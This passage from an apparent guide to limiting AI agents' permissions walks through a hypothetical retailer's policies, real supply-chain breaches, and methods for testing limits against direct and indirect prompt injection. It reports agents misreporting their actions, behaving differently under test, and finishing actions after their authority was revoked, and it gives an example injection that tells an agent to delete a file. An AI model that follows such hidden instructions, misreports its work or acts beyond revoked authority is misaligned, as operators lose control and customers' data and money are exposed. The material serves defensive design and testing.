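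In Microsoft's identity system, Entra, an agent can request access on an employee's behalf. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a request that contains a token for the agent, a token for the employee, and the scope the agent wants. Entra validates both tokens before it issues a third token for the order service. But a scope such as "read orders" doesn't limit the agent to one customer or ticket, and neither does the employee's identity, because support employees may read any customer's orders.

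Google's gateway can check which agent is calling and which tool it is trying to use. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* gives the example of a customer-support agent that may read support tickets but not delete or update database records. The attributes listed in the overview don't include a tool's inputs or the person making the request, so the retailer's rule becomes "the support agent may use the order-reading tool". For some web services, a rule can also match the path in the address, which might contain a customer number, but the retailer would then need a separate rule for each of its million customers.

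A Google rule can require that a tool be read-only. To check this, the gateway relies on a label in the registry that lists the tool, according to Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*. If someone has labelled a tool read-only by mistake, the gateway will let the agent use it to make changes.

The hosted sales application might offer only one broad scope for reading orders. If it accepts only an API key, the key may not identify the employee or even the agent.

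| System | What the rule becomes | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| AWS gateway | This user may read orders for the customer in the token | Whether the ticket is open, or who owns an order |
| Microsoft Entra | This agent may read orders on this employee's behalf | Which customer or ticket |
| Google gateway | This agent may use the order-reading tool | Which employee, customer or ticket |
| Application with broad scopes | This connection may read orders | Which employee, customer or ticket, and sometimes which agent |

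Prohibitions are easier to translate because, on both Amazon's and Google's gateways, a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that allows it. The retailer can therefore ban bulk exports on each gateway if exports have their own tool, but it still has to repeat the ban everywhere. For emergencies, AWS provides a one-line rule that stops every tool call through a gateway, but that rule wouldn't stop an agent that uses Google's gateway or runs on a laptop.

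The order service is the best place to check the customer and the ticket, because every request for the retailer's own order data ends there. The service can require a ticket number with each request, then confirm that the ticket is open and concerns that customer. The retailer can't add this check to the hosted application, but it can run the check in a small service of its own in front of the application and keep the application's token there. Anyone who stole that token could still read every order.

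### Proving an agent's identity to another cloud

Before a cloud can apply any policy to a visiting agent, it has to know which agent is calling. Companies have often handled this by copying a long-lived key from one cloud to the other, and anyone who finds such a key can use it. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced an alternative based on short-lived signed tokens. AWS describes how a workload, meaning a program that runs in its cloud, uses one:

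1. The workload asks Amazon's token service for a token.
2. The token service checks the request and returns a signed token that identifies the workload.
3. The workload sends the token to the other cloud.
4. The other cloud confirms that it trusts the issuer and downloads Amazon's public keys.
5. It uses the keys to verify the signature, checks the token's expiry, subject and intended recipient, and then grants access.

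By default, the token names the AWS identity the agent runs under, so the other cloud can't tell which employee asked. AWS's *GetWebIdentityToken*, from the documentation for Amazon's China regions, describes a second mode that names the person or workload behind the session. A token lasts between one minute and one hour, with a default of five minutes. It can include up to 50 tags, which the retailer could use for the customer and ticket numbers.

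The workload that requests the token chooses those tags. Amazon's signature proves who requested the token, not that the ticket number is correct. If the model could fill in the tags, a hidden instruction could make it enter another customer's ticket number, so the harness should fill them in from the ticket system. The tags have no effect unless the receiving cloud has a policy that uses them.

A Microsoft research project, described in Microsoft's *Next*, tried a complete exchange between two clouds in April 2026. An agent on a Google virtual machine called a budget service in Microsoft's cloud. The agent exchanged its Google token for an Entra token containing a role for reading budgets, and it needed a separate certificate to connect. The service accepted a call only if it recognised the certificate, its rules permitted the operation, the token was valid, and the agent's risk rating was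 acceptable.

All six test scenarios passed. The agent could read the budget but not submit one, and it lost access when the researchers raised its risk rating. The test shows that an agent can take an identity and a role from one cloud to another without a stored secret. However, it covered only one agent with one read-only role, and it included no limits on individual records. Neither the project nor the providers' documentation measures how often a limit loosens or disappears between clouds.

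### What hosted agents may do by default

A hosted agent has some permissions before the operator writes any policy. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* lists default access to a model and to the agent's own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes. These defaults seem reasonable because they mostly cover the agent's own data.

Granting permissions to a whole group of agents is a bigger risk. Google lets an administrator grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation, including agents not yet deployed. It suggests doing this for common needs such as logging, but granting access to data agent by agent. If the retailer gave the whole project a role for reading orders, an employee's experimental agent in that project would get it too.

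Google Cloud also warns that an agent's permissions stay in the policies after someone deletes the agent. A replacement doesn't inherit them, because it gets a new identity even if its name and code are the same. However, it would still receive any role granted to the whole project.

Microsoft has a similar way to share permissions. A company creates agent identities from a blueprint, and according to Microsoft, permissions granted to the blueprint go to all of them. The blueprint also holds the credentials its agents use to sign in, so someone who compromises those credentials may affect every agent under it, according to an independent analysis by Compass Security (2026). The retailer should therefore give its support agent and finance agent separate blueprints.

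These sources explain how an agent could end up with too much access, but they don't measure how often that happens.

### Agents on employees' devices

Cloud controls may not apply to an agent on an employee's computer. Suppose one of the retailer's developers uses a coding agent to fix the order page. The agent runs in her session, so it can open her files, use websites where her browser is logged in, and read the keys her other programs have stored. If she has saved a password for the order database, the agent can connect to it directly, bypassing the gateway and presenting only her credentials.

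Reading a local file may produce no network traffic, so a network monitor wouldn't record it. Google binds each hosted agent's token to the environment the agent runs in, so a stolen token is useless elsewhere. This wouldn't restrain a coding agent on a developer's machine, because the developer's credentials already work there.

The people who can reach the coding agent are also different. They include those who write the web pages, software packages and bug reports it reads, most of whom have no connection with the retailer.

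The retailer can restrict such an agent in three ways:

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach | Anything inside the sandbox, and tools that run outside it |
| Separate account | Use of the employee's files, browser logins and stored keys | Whatever the new account can open |
| Managed tool list | Tools and tool servers that the agent can load | Every use of a permitted tool |

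A managed tool list is probably the easiest limit to apply to thousands of computers. It does little if the list includes a command line, which can run almost any program. Coding agents usually need one. A sandbox restricts the command line, though sandboxing alone didn't lower the risk of data theft in the MATRA assessment of OpenClaw.

A separate account removes most of the authority the agent would otherwise inherit and gives other services a distinct identity to log and block. It is less convenient because the developer has to share each project folder with the agent and sign it in to each service it needs. The retailer could start with a separate account, run the agent's commands in a sandbox under that account, and use the managed list to block unapproved tool servers. It should also keep passwords for the live order database off developers' laptops.

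Desktop agents that work through a browser are harder to distinguish from the employees who use them, because employees often want the agent to use their existing logins. If a support employee lets one operate the staff console, every click appears to come from her. As with impersonation, the payment service could enforce her $200 limit but not a separate limit for the agent. For larger refunds, the retailer could require her to confirm on a phone that the agent can't control.

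### Salesloft Drift

An outside application can have authority over a company's data without running on the company's systems. Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, a sales software company. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let any website visitor contact it, and had also connected Drift to the Salesforce account where it kept support cases (Cloudflare, 2025).

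According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an attacker got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other systems. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used these tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

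According to Cloudflare's timeline, the attacker listed the types of data in the company's Salesforce account on 12 August. Five days later, the attacker used a bulk export to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

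A map of who could reach this chatbot might well list website visitors and employees but miss the supplier and anyone who obtained the tokens that the supplier stored. The attacker didn't need to send the chatbot a message, so defences against prompt injection would have made no difference. The theft was possible because the connection allowed bulk reading of support cases. Cloudflare doesn't explain what access Drift needed, but a website chat tool should rarely have to export every case.

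How far the damage spread depended on what each customer had connected to Drift. Sophos (2025) had not connected Drift directly to Salesforce, and it credits this with significantly reducing the risk to its customers' data. Elastic found no effect on its Salesforce account, but found that one email account was open to the attacker through a separate connection called Drift Email. Larsen and colleagues confirm that the attacker read email from a very small number of Google accounts and could reach only accounts specifically linked to Drift.

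Salesloft revoked the Salesforce connections on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the attack on 23 August, six days after the export. A three-minute export leaves little time to respond to an alert. If the retailer uses a similar tool, it should let the connection create cases but not read them, or at least cap how many records it can read. Cloudflare also recommends restricting which internet addresses a supplier's connection can be used from.

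### Vercel and Context AI

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, was not a customer of Context AI, the supplier involved in its breach. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) explains that it had offered consumers a workspace in which AI agents could act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026, Context AI discovered that someone had broken into its cloud environment. It later concluded that the intruder had probably taken some users' tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which provides email and file storage.

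Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached internal systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. The attacker got only variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive, but Vercel told customers to treat any secrets among them as exposed.

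Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few additional accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

The missing personas here are Context AI, an outside agent service that one Vercel employee had connected without the company buying it, and anyone who could steal its tokens. Context AI wouldn't have been on a list of Vercel's suppliers, but a review of the permissions employees had granted to outside applications could have revealed the connection.

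Vercel traces the incident to the compromise of Context AI, while Context AI points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Both explanations can be true, but the retailer controls only its own settings. It can require an administrator to approve any outside application that requests access to email or files.

The damage also went well beyond the employee's email and files. Neither company explains exactly how the token led to control of the whole account, but that account then gave access to others. The retailer's record of what a connection can reach should therefore include any system that someone could enter with the connected account, for example through a shared login or a password-reset email.

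### One limit for the whole task

Since the Drift theft, Cloudflare has proposed the Agent Access Model (2026), which applies one limit to an entire task. The limit covers every tool call and network connection, including those made by other programs the task starts.

The operator first approves a template for each kind of task. When a task begins, the system combines the template with the other sources of authority, much like the intersection rule:

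C₀ = T ∩ E ∩ G ∩ R.

T is the template, E is what the requester is entitled to, G is what the agent may do, and R is what the owner of each resource allows. Cloudflare calls the result the capability ceiling. The ceiling can fall during the task but never rise, so

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

If the agent needs more authority, someone has to authorise a new task. The harness checks each tool call against the agent's limits, and the network separately checks each outgoing connection against them, so a bug in one check is less likely to let the agent exceed them.

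A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet lowers the ceiling. The operator decides in advance which data is sensitive and which permissions the task loses when the agent reads it. The harness holds the data back until every checkpoint has confirmed the change. A support ticket at the retailer might begin with permission to read one customer's orders, ask the delivery company about a parcel, and reply to the customer. Before the agent receives the customer's record, the ratchet would remove the connection to the delivery company. If a delivery note contained an instruction to send the customer's history there, both checkpoints would block the transfer.

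The same rule would block a legitimate question to the delivery company later in the ticket. Cloudflare accepts that a broad ratchet policy will stop harmless work along with attacks. It suggests using the refusals to improve the template, with a person approving each change.

The model also requires every checkpoint to use the same names for operations, resources and tasks. Shared names would reduce the mismatch between the retailer's four policies, but the retailer would have to build much of the model. Cloudflare notes that current token standards don't define the task template or the ratchet.

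The model works only if the agent can't bypass the checkpoints. A coding agent that runs freely on a laptop can bypass them, and so can an outside application that calls Salesforce from its own servers. Cloudflare would bind each token to a secret key, so that a thief couldn't use the token alone. That might not have stopped the Drift attack, because an intruder in the supplier's systems might also have taken the keys. Even an approved call leaves the operator's control once it reaches another company's tool server, which has its own access to other systems.

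It also assumes that each task has one source of authority, fixed before the work starts. Cloudflare says it can't yet solve the group-chat problem that South describes, where people with different permissions share one agent. Such an agent could keep each person's work separate or use only the permissions that everyone shares, but both options make it less useful. The retailer can avoid much of this problem by treating each support ticket as a separate task.

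Cloudflare reports no tests of the model and sells the kind of network and computing services the model requires. It suggests starting small, by choosing one agent with a well-defined job, giving it short-lived credentials, and routing all its tool calls and connections through checkpoints. The retailer's nightly complaint summary would be a good candidate because it has a fixed job and sends its results to one place.

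## Testing the limits and keeping them current

The retailer's limits are spread across its gateway, payment service, order service and several cloud policies, and a mistake in any of them could allow a forbidden action. The security team can use the persona table as a list of tests, because each cell shows whether a persona may cause an operation.

### Turning the persona table into tests

For each forbidden cell, a tester tries to trigger the operation in two ways. In a direct test, the tester poses as the persona and asks through its usual channel, for example by requesting a refund on the contact form. In an indirect test, the tester hides the request in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a delivery note or an email that an employee wants summarised. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its benchmark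 of attacks on the models inside agents. It counts tool descriptions as an indirect route, so the retailer should test those too.

The table has 24 forbidden cells, and each of the five cells marked "own" also contains a prohibition, which makes 29 to test. For example, a signed-in customer may read only her own order, so a tester has to try to read someone else's. The team can check the six prohibitions on the agent's settings by confirming that the running agent has no settings tool.

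The allowed cells need tests as well, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every test of the forbidden ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that keeps the whole operation fixed, including the amount and recipient, and changes only the evidence of permission. Two versions of each scenario are lawful and two are forbidden, so a system that always allows or always blocks gets half of them wrong. The retailer could test the same $30 refund for a support employee with current refund rights and for one who has moved to the warehouse.

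Testing cells separately can still miss a harmful combination. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), nine models judged agents' actions one at a time in scenarios where individually acceptable actions added up to a leak. Eight models blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth intervened in three. All nine caught an overt violation every time. When the same models could compare two executions of a scenario, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials. The retailer should add tests in which every step is allowed but the result isn't, such as reading one customer's record for an employee and then using it in a reply to another customer.

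### Four measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Forbidden actions completed | Forbidden attempts that took effect, divided by all forbidden attempts |
| Legitimate tasks blocked | Allowed tasks that the limits stopped, divided by all allowed tasks |
| Approvals per task | Questions put to people, divided by all tasks |
| Time to revoke access | Time from the decision to stop until no system accepts further actions under the old authority |

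The team should check the payment ledger and the mail server to see what the agent actually did, because it can say that it is unable to issue a refund it has already paid.

A control can also block a forbidden action without correctly applying the rule against it. Jing and colleagues tested guardrail models that review an action before it runs. One model let through none of 80 forbidden actions with either of two output formats, but it allowed 71 of 80 lawful actions with one format and only 10 with the other. With the worse format, 58 of the 80 forbidden actions were stopped only because software couldn't parse the model's answer and blocked the action by default. Fixing such a parser could reveal bad decisions that the errors had hidden.

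Adding another reviewer can also do more harm than good. On 1,215 requests from existing access policies, one model made a single incorrect approval. A second reviewer removed that error but rejected 171 more lawful requests.

The team should count approvals separately from refusals, because a user could still have approved the calls that PAuth "blocked".

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the team makes 20 attempts in each of the table's 24 forbidden cells, for a total of 480 runs, and none succeeds. If each attempt in a cell succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

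p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 20 attempts, the bound is 13.9%. A cell that lets through about one attempt in seven could therefore still pass by luck, which is also why the 20 clean runs in the EAIR repair test leave so much doubt. To bring the bound down to 1%, the team needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

or 299 clean attempts per cell. Over 24 cells, that comes to 7,176 runs.

Pooling the 480 clean runs gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the average success rate of attempts across the 24 cells. The rate in any one cell could be much higher. If 14% of attempts got through in one cell and none in the other 23, the average would still be below 0.6%.

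If an attempt succeeds, the team should fix the limit and restart the count for that cell, since the earlier runs tested a different system.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and resemble those the agent will meet in use. If a tester sends the same email 299 times, the result shows only how consistently the agent handles that wording. An attacker can change the wording after each refusal and keep using whatever works. One wording might succeed nearly every time, even if the average success rate across all wordings is very low. And even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 emails would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

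Bazinska and colleagues warn that fixed collections of attacks don't adapt or fit the agent's context. They collected 194,331 unique attacks through a public game where people tried to break specific agents, and they ran the attacks in their benchmark repeatedly because a model's responses vary. They regard manual red teaming, in which skilled people attack a system to find its weaknesses, as the gold standard, though it is hard to scale. The retailer can use automated attacks to estimate ordinary failure rates and give human testers a fixed number of days to break the most important limits. If the testers don't succeed, it should report "no route found in five days", because it can't calculate a probability from that result.

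Repeating a test adds little when ordinary software enforces the limit, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. The team should instead vary the order number, amount, requester and expiry time, and send the forbidden calls directly to the gateway.

The most damaging prohibitions should get the most attempts. For the retailer, these are probably refunds and customer records:

| Prohibited operation | Prohibitions | Attempts for each | Runs |
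|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund or read a customer record | 10 | 299 | 2,990 |
| Read an order, draft a reply or send a reply | 13 | 20 | 260 |
| Change settings | 6 | Configuration check | 0 |

This plan takes 3,250 runs, compared with 8,671 if the team made 299 attempts for each of the 29 prohibitions. The plan should mix direct and indirect attacks, and the 1% bound then applies to that mix. A separate 1% bound for each route would take 299 attempts through each route.

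### Separating a hijacked model from a harmful result

When a test ends without an unauthorised refund, the model may have ignored the hidden instruction, or it may have followed the instruction and the gateway may have refused the call. The retailer needs to know which happened, because it may later replace the model or change the gateway.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures the two events separately. Let q be the model's request and I the set of requests that the user's task authorises. The model is compromised if

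q ∉ I.

The result is harmful if the request is outside I and the service executes it. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize a file, and text in the file tells the agent to delete it. An agent that requests the deletion is compromised, but the file is lost only if the service executes the request.

To compare permissions fairly, Hagverdiyev uses a method called paired replay:

1. The model reads the malicious content and chooses its next request.
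2. Software saves that request exactly.
3. Software resets the test environment and submits the request with broad permissions.
4. It resets the environment again and submits the same request with permissions limited to the task.

If the model were rerun for each set of permissions, it might request a deletion under one and a harmless read under the other, and the comparison would then partly reflect chance.

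The main experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and five small models with three to eight billion parameters. With broad permissions, 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions after the attack led to harmful actions, depending on the model. None did under any of the three versions of limited permissions, and the service did not refuse any permitted requests.

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and 1,649 of these led to harmful actions under the broad permissions. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as naming something that didn't exist. A test that counted every failed request as a success for the limited permissions would have exaggerated their benefit.

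A correctly working check should produce this zero, because people had written the exact permissions for each task in advance. The experiment doesn't show that a company can write such permissions reliably. Such permissions also don't cover every kind of harm. In an earlier pilot, an agent paid the same legitimate bill twice because its permission to pay the bill didn't limit the number of payments.

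### Tasks that never worked

Hagverdiyev also tried the method on six AgentDojo tasks with one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Each task ran twice under every combination of attack or no attack, broad or limited permissions, and paired or independent sampling, for a total of 96 runs. Under attack, the benchmark flagged 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and none of 24 with limited ones. Limited permissions lowered the share of flagged runs by 58.3 percentage points with paired sampling and 33.3 with independent sampling.

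These numbers are weaker evidence than they look because the agent often failed before the permissions mattered. In the refund task, it never reached the malicious text or completed the refund. It also never completed a task to adjust a rent payment. Of the 96 runs, 32 ended because the model produced an invalid request.

The refund task therefore adds zeros to the attack count without testing the limits. Only 17 of the 24 attacked runs with limited permissions reached the malicious text. Even if those 17 runs were independent, which they weren't, finding no flags among them would leave an upper bound of about 16% on the flag rate. The rent task also can't show whether limited permissions preserve useful work, because the agent couldn't do the work with either set of permissions.

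The results still support limiting permissions, since the main experiment is much larger and points the same way. But they provide no evidence about refunds on AgentDojo, the case closest to the retailer's. The gap between 58.3 and 33.3 points also doesn't show that paired sampling is better, because the 95% intervals are wide and overlap heavily (25.0 to 91.7 and 8.3 to 66.7 points).

A more capable model can cause the opposite problem by making no out-of-scope requests, which leaves the permissions untested. Hagverdiyev tried two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, and neither made an out-of-scope request in a combined 487 valid decisions under attack. This is encouraging about the models, but it doesn't show whether the permissions work. The retailer should first confirm that its agent can complete each test task when it is not under attack, and then report how many attacks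 reached the model. If the model never attempts a forbidden call, testers can write the calls themselves and submit them to a test copy of the payment service.

### What a log must record

A log should let an investigator find out who authorised an action. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposed rules for this, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted their draft in September 2026. The July version, published by the IETF (2026), sets out seven minimum items. For the $30 refund, they might look like this:

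| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Finance agent |
| Person or system it acts for | The support employee |
| Tool or resource | Payment service |
| Action requested and decision | Issue refund: allowed |
| Time and a shared request number | 11:04, request 8812 |
| Risk rating that affected the decision | Normal |
| Any withdrawal of access, and its cause | None |

These entries would look the same for an $80 refund on someone else's order. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum omits the values in a call, such as the recipient of an email. The retailer should therefore add the order number, the amount and the approval that covered them. Surapani and colleagues also recommend recording the rule that produced the decision and the chain of delegation at the time of the call.

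Under the IETF draft, a confirmation in the agent's own interface must be tied to permission from the authorization server, so a click in the agent's chat window isn't sufficient evidence of approval. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, but the authorization server's complete log has no matching approval. That one email disproves the firm's claim. If the server had lost its log for that hour, the correct finding would be that nobody can tell whether the email was approved.

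In another part of the example, the agent's signed log lists three emails but the mail gateway shows four. The signature protects the entries in the log but can't reveal one the agent never wrote. In an experiment Zhao cites, a tamper-evident log written by the agent's own harness exposed none of 28 omitted or invented entries, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all of them. The retailer's payment service should keep its own record, and the team should regularly compare it with the agent's log to find refunds that appear in only one.

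*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for a coherent audit trail across multiple agents to whoever runs the software that coordinates them. For the support and finance agents, that is the retailer. The retailer should also restrict who can read the logs, because Surapani and colleagues warn that complete logs can contain personal data and be an attractive target for attackers.

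### When a change needs a new review

Test results apply to the system that the team tested. Zhou and Zhang argue that operators must reassess authorization as workflows evolve, and several kinds of change should trigger a review at the retailer:

| Change | What to review | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Rules that exist only in the instructions | All prohibitions and allowed tasks |
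| New or altered tool | Which personas may cause its actions | One new cell for each persona, plus combinations with other tools |
| New channel or persona | Who can write to it and how they prove their identity | A new row of the table |
| New workflow | The purpose statement and the task's limits | The affected cells and every handover |
| New gateway or reviewer rule | Which earlier decisions it changes | The same saved requests, before and after |

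A model change warrants a full retest even if the new model is larger or scores better on other tasks. Bazinska and colleagues compared 34 models and found that size did not correlate with resistance to attack, though stronger reasoning helped.

The team should compare results request by request, because totals can hide new failures. When Jing and colleagues changed how a model returned its decisions, some lawful requests began to succeed and others stopped succeeding in five of six comparisons. The net change ranged from a loss of 3 to a gain of 27. A retailer that saw only the gain might not notice that customers with missing parcels could no longer get refunds.

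The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently when they are being tested, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. Test tickets should therefore look like ordinary ones, and the team should run some through the live channel with test accounts.

### Permission creep

Permissions also accumulate when nobody is redesigning the agent. Suppose the retailer moves its customer records to a new database and lets the support agent export them in bulk for a week, but nobody removes the permission after the move. Some months later, the retailer connects the agent to a new messaging tool, and the reviewer checks only that tool. The agent can now export the whole customer list and send it outside the company.

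An access review compares what the agent can do with what its purpose requires. If G is the set of permissions the agent has and P is the set its purpose allows, the excess is

G − P,

meaning everything in G that isn't in P. In this example, the excess is the bulk export. The team should take G from the live systems.

Microsoft recommends using tools that analyse an agent's combined access, regularly removing stale permissions, and requiring approval when a workflow changes substantially. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges and periodically comparing the register of approved agents with those running. It also advises against letting agents change their own privileges.

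Usage logs can help the team find permissions to remove, but an unused permission may still be necessary. For example, the agent may need to issue a $1,000 refund only a few times a year. After removing a permission, the team should rerun the allowed tasks to check that it hasn't blocked legitimate work. A quarterly review seems a reasonable starting point for an agent that issues refunds, with extra reviews after the changes listed above.

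### Rehearsing a shutdown

A stop button can report success while work continues elsewhere. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain what each common signal proves:

| Signal | What it proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | A service accepted the request to cancel | Work already under way may finish |
| Program exited | That program stopped | Other agents, queues and scheduled jobs may continue |
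| Token revoked | That token should no longer work | Tokens derived from it may still work, and accepted requests may finish |

They tested these cases in a small simulation with no outside services. An already scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the original authority. It failed in the runs that also blocked the old authority at the receiving service. For the retailer, this means the payment service itself must refuse refunds from a stopped task.

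A block on a task should apply only to that task. If an employee stops one batch of refunds, the finance agent should still be able to pay another employee's legitimate refund.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) shows why task completion is a poor measure of whether an agent stays within its authority. In 90 browser runs with a Qwen model, the agent reached the requested end state in 89. In 70 of those runs, it completed the action after its authority had become invalid.

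The retailer can rehearse a shutdown with test orders and a test payment account:

1. The support agent passes the finance agent a long list of small refunds.
2. Partway through, an employee stops the task, and the team starts a timer.
3. The team disables the task's authority, revokes its tokens and blocks further refunds for it at the payment service.
4. It watches the payment ledger, the queue and any scheduled jobs, and records the last refund that gets through.
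5. It restarts the agents and checks that the old task doesn't resume.
6. It reverses the unwanted refunds and confirms that other employees' tasks still work.

If the team can't inspect a queue or an outside service, it should record the result as unknown. Zhu and Wang likewise do not treat a timeout as proof that work has stopped.

How quickly access can be revoked depends partly on how services check tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes tokens that last about five minutes, so a revoked token could keep working for up to that long. It also describes an alternative in which services check with a central server that a token is still valid. This lets a service refuse the next call after revocation, but every call takes longer. The delay is probably worthwhile for refunds, while short-lived tokens alone may be enough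 for reading public product information.

Microsoft recommends practising recovery as well as revocation, including replacing credentials and undoing unwanted changes.

### Signs that scoping has failed

Some problems are visible without an attack:

- **Several agents share one credential.** The logs can't distinguish them, and the retailer can't cut off one without stopping the others.
- **Temporary access has no end date.** It will last until someone remembers to remove it.
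- **An agent still has the administrator role from its pilot.** The team probably never worked out which permissions the job needs.
- **The only barrier to an action is a sentence in the instructions.** A hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake could bypass it.
- **The log contains the agent's replies but not its tool calls and access decisions.** An investigator can read what the agent told a customer but can't establish who authorised the refund.
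- **A running agent is missing from the register.** It may have no owner, and a shutdown plan based on the register will miss it.
- **Employees approve every request within seconds.** They may be clicking without reading, or the limits may be too narrow for the work.
- **The payment service shows refunds that the agent's log doesn't.** Either the log is incomplete or something else is using the agent's credentials.
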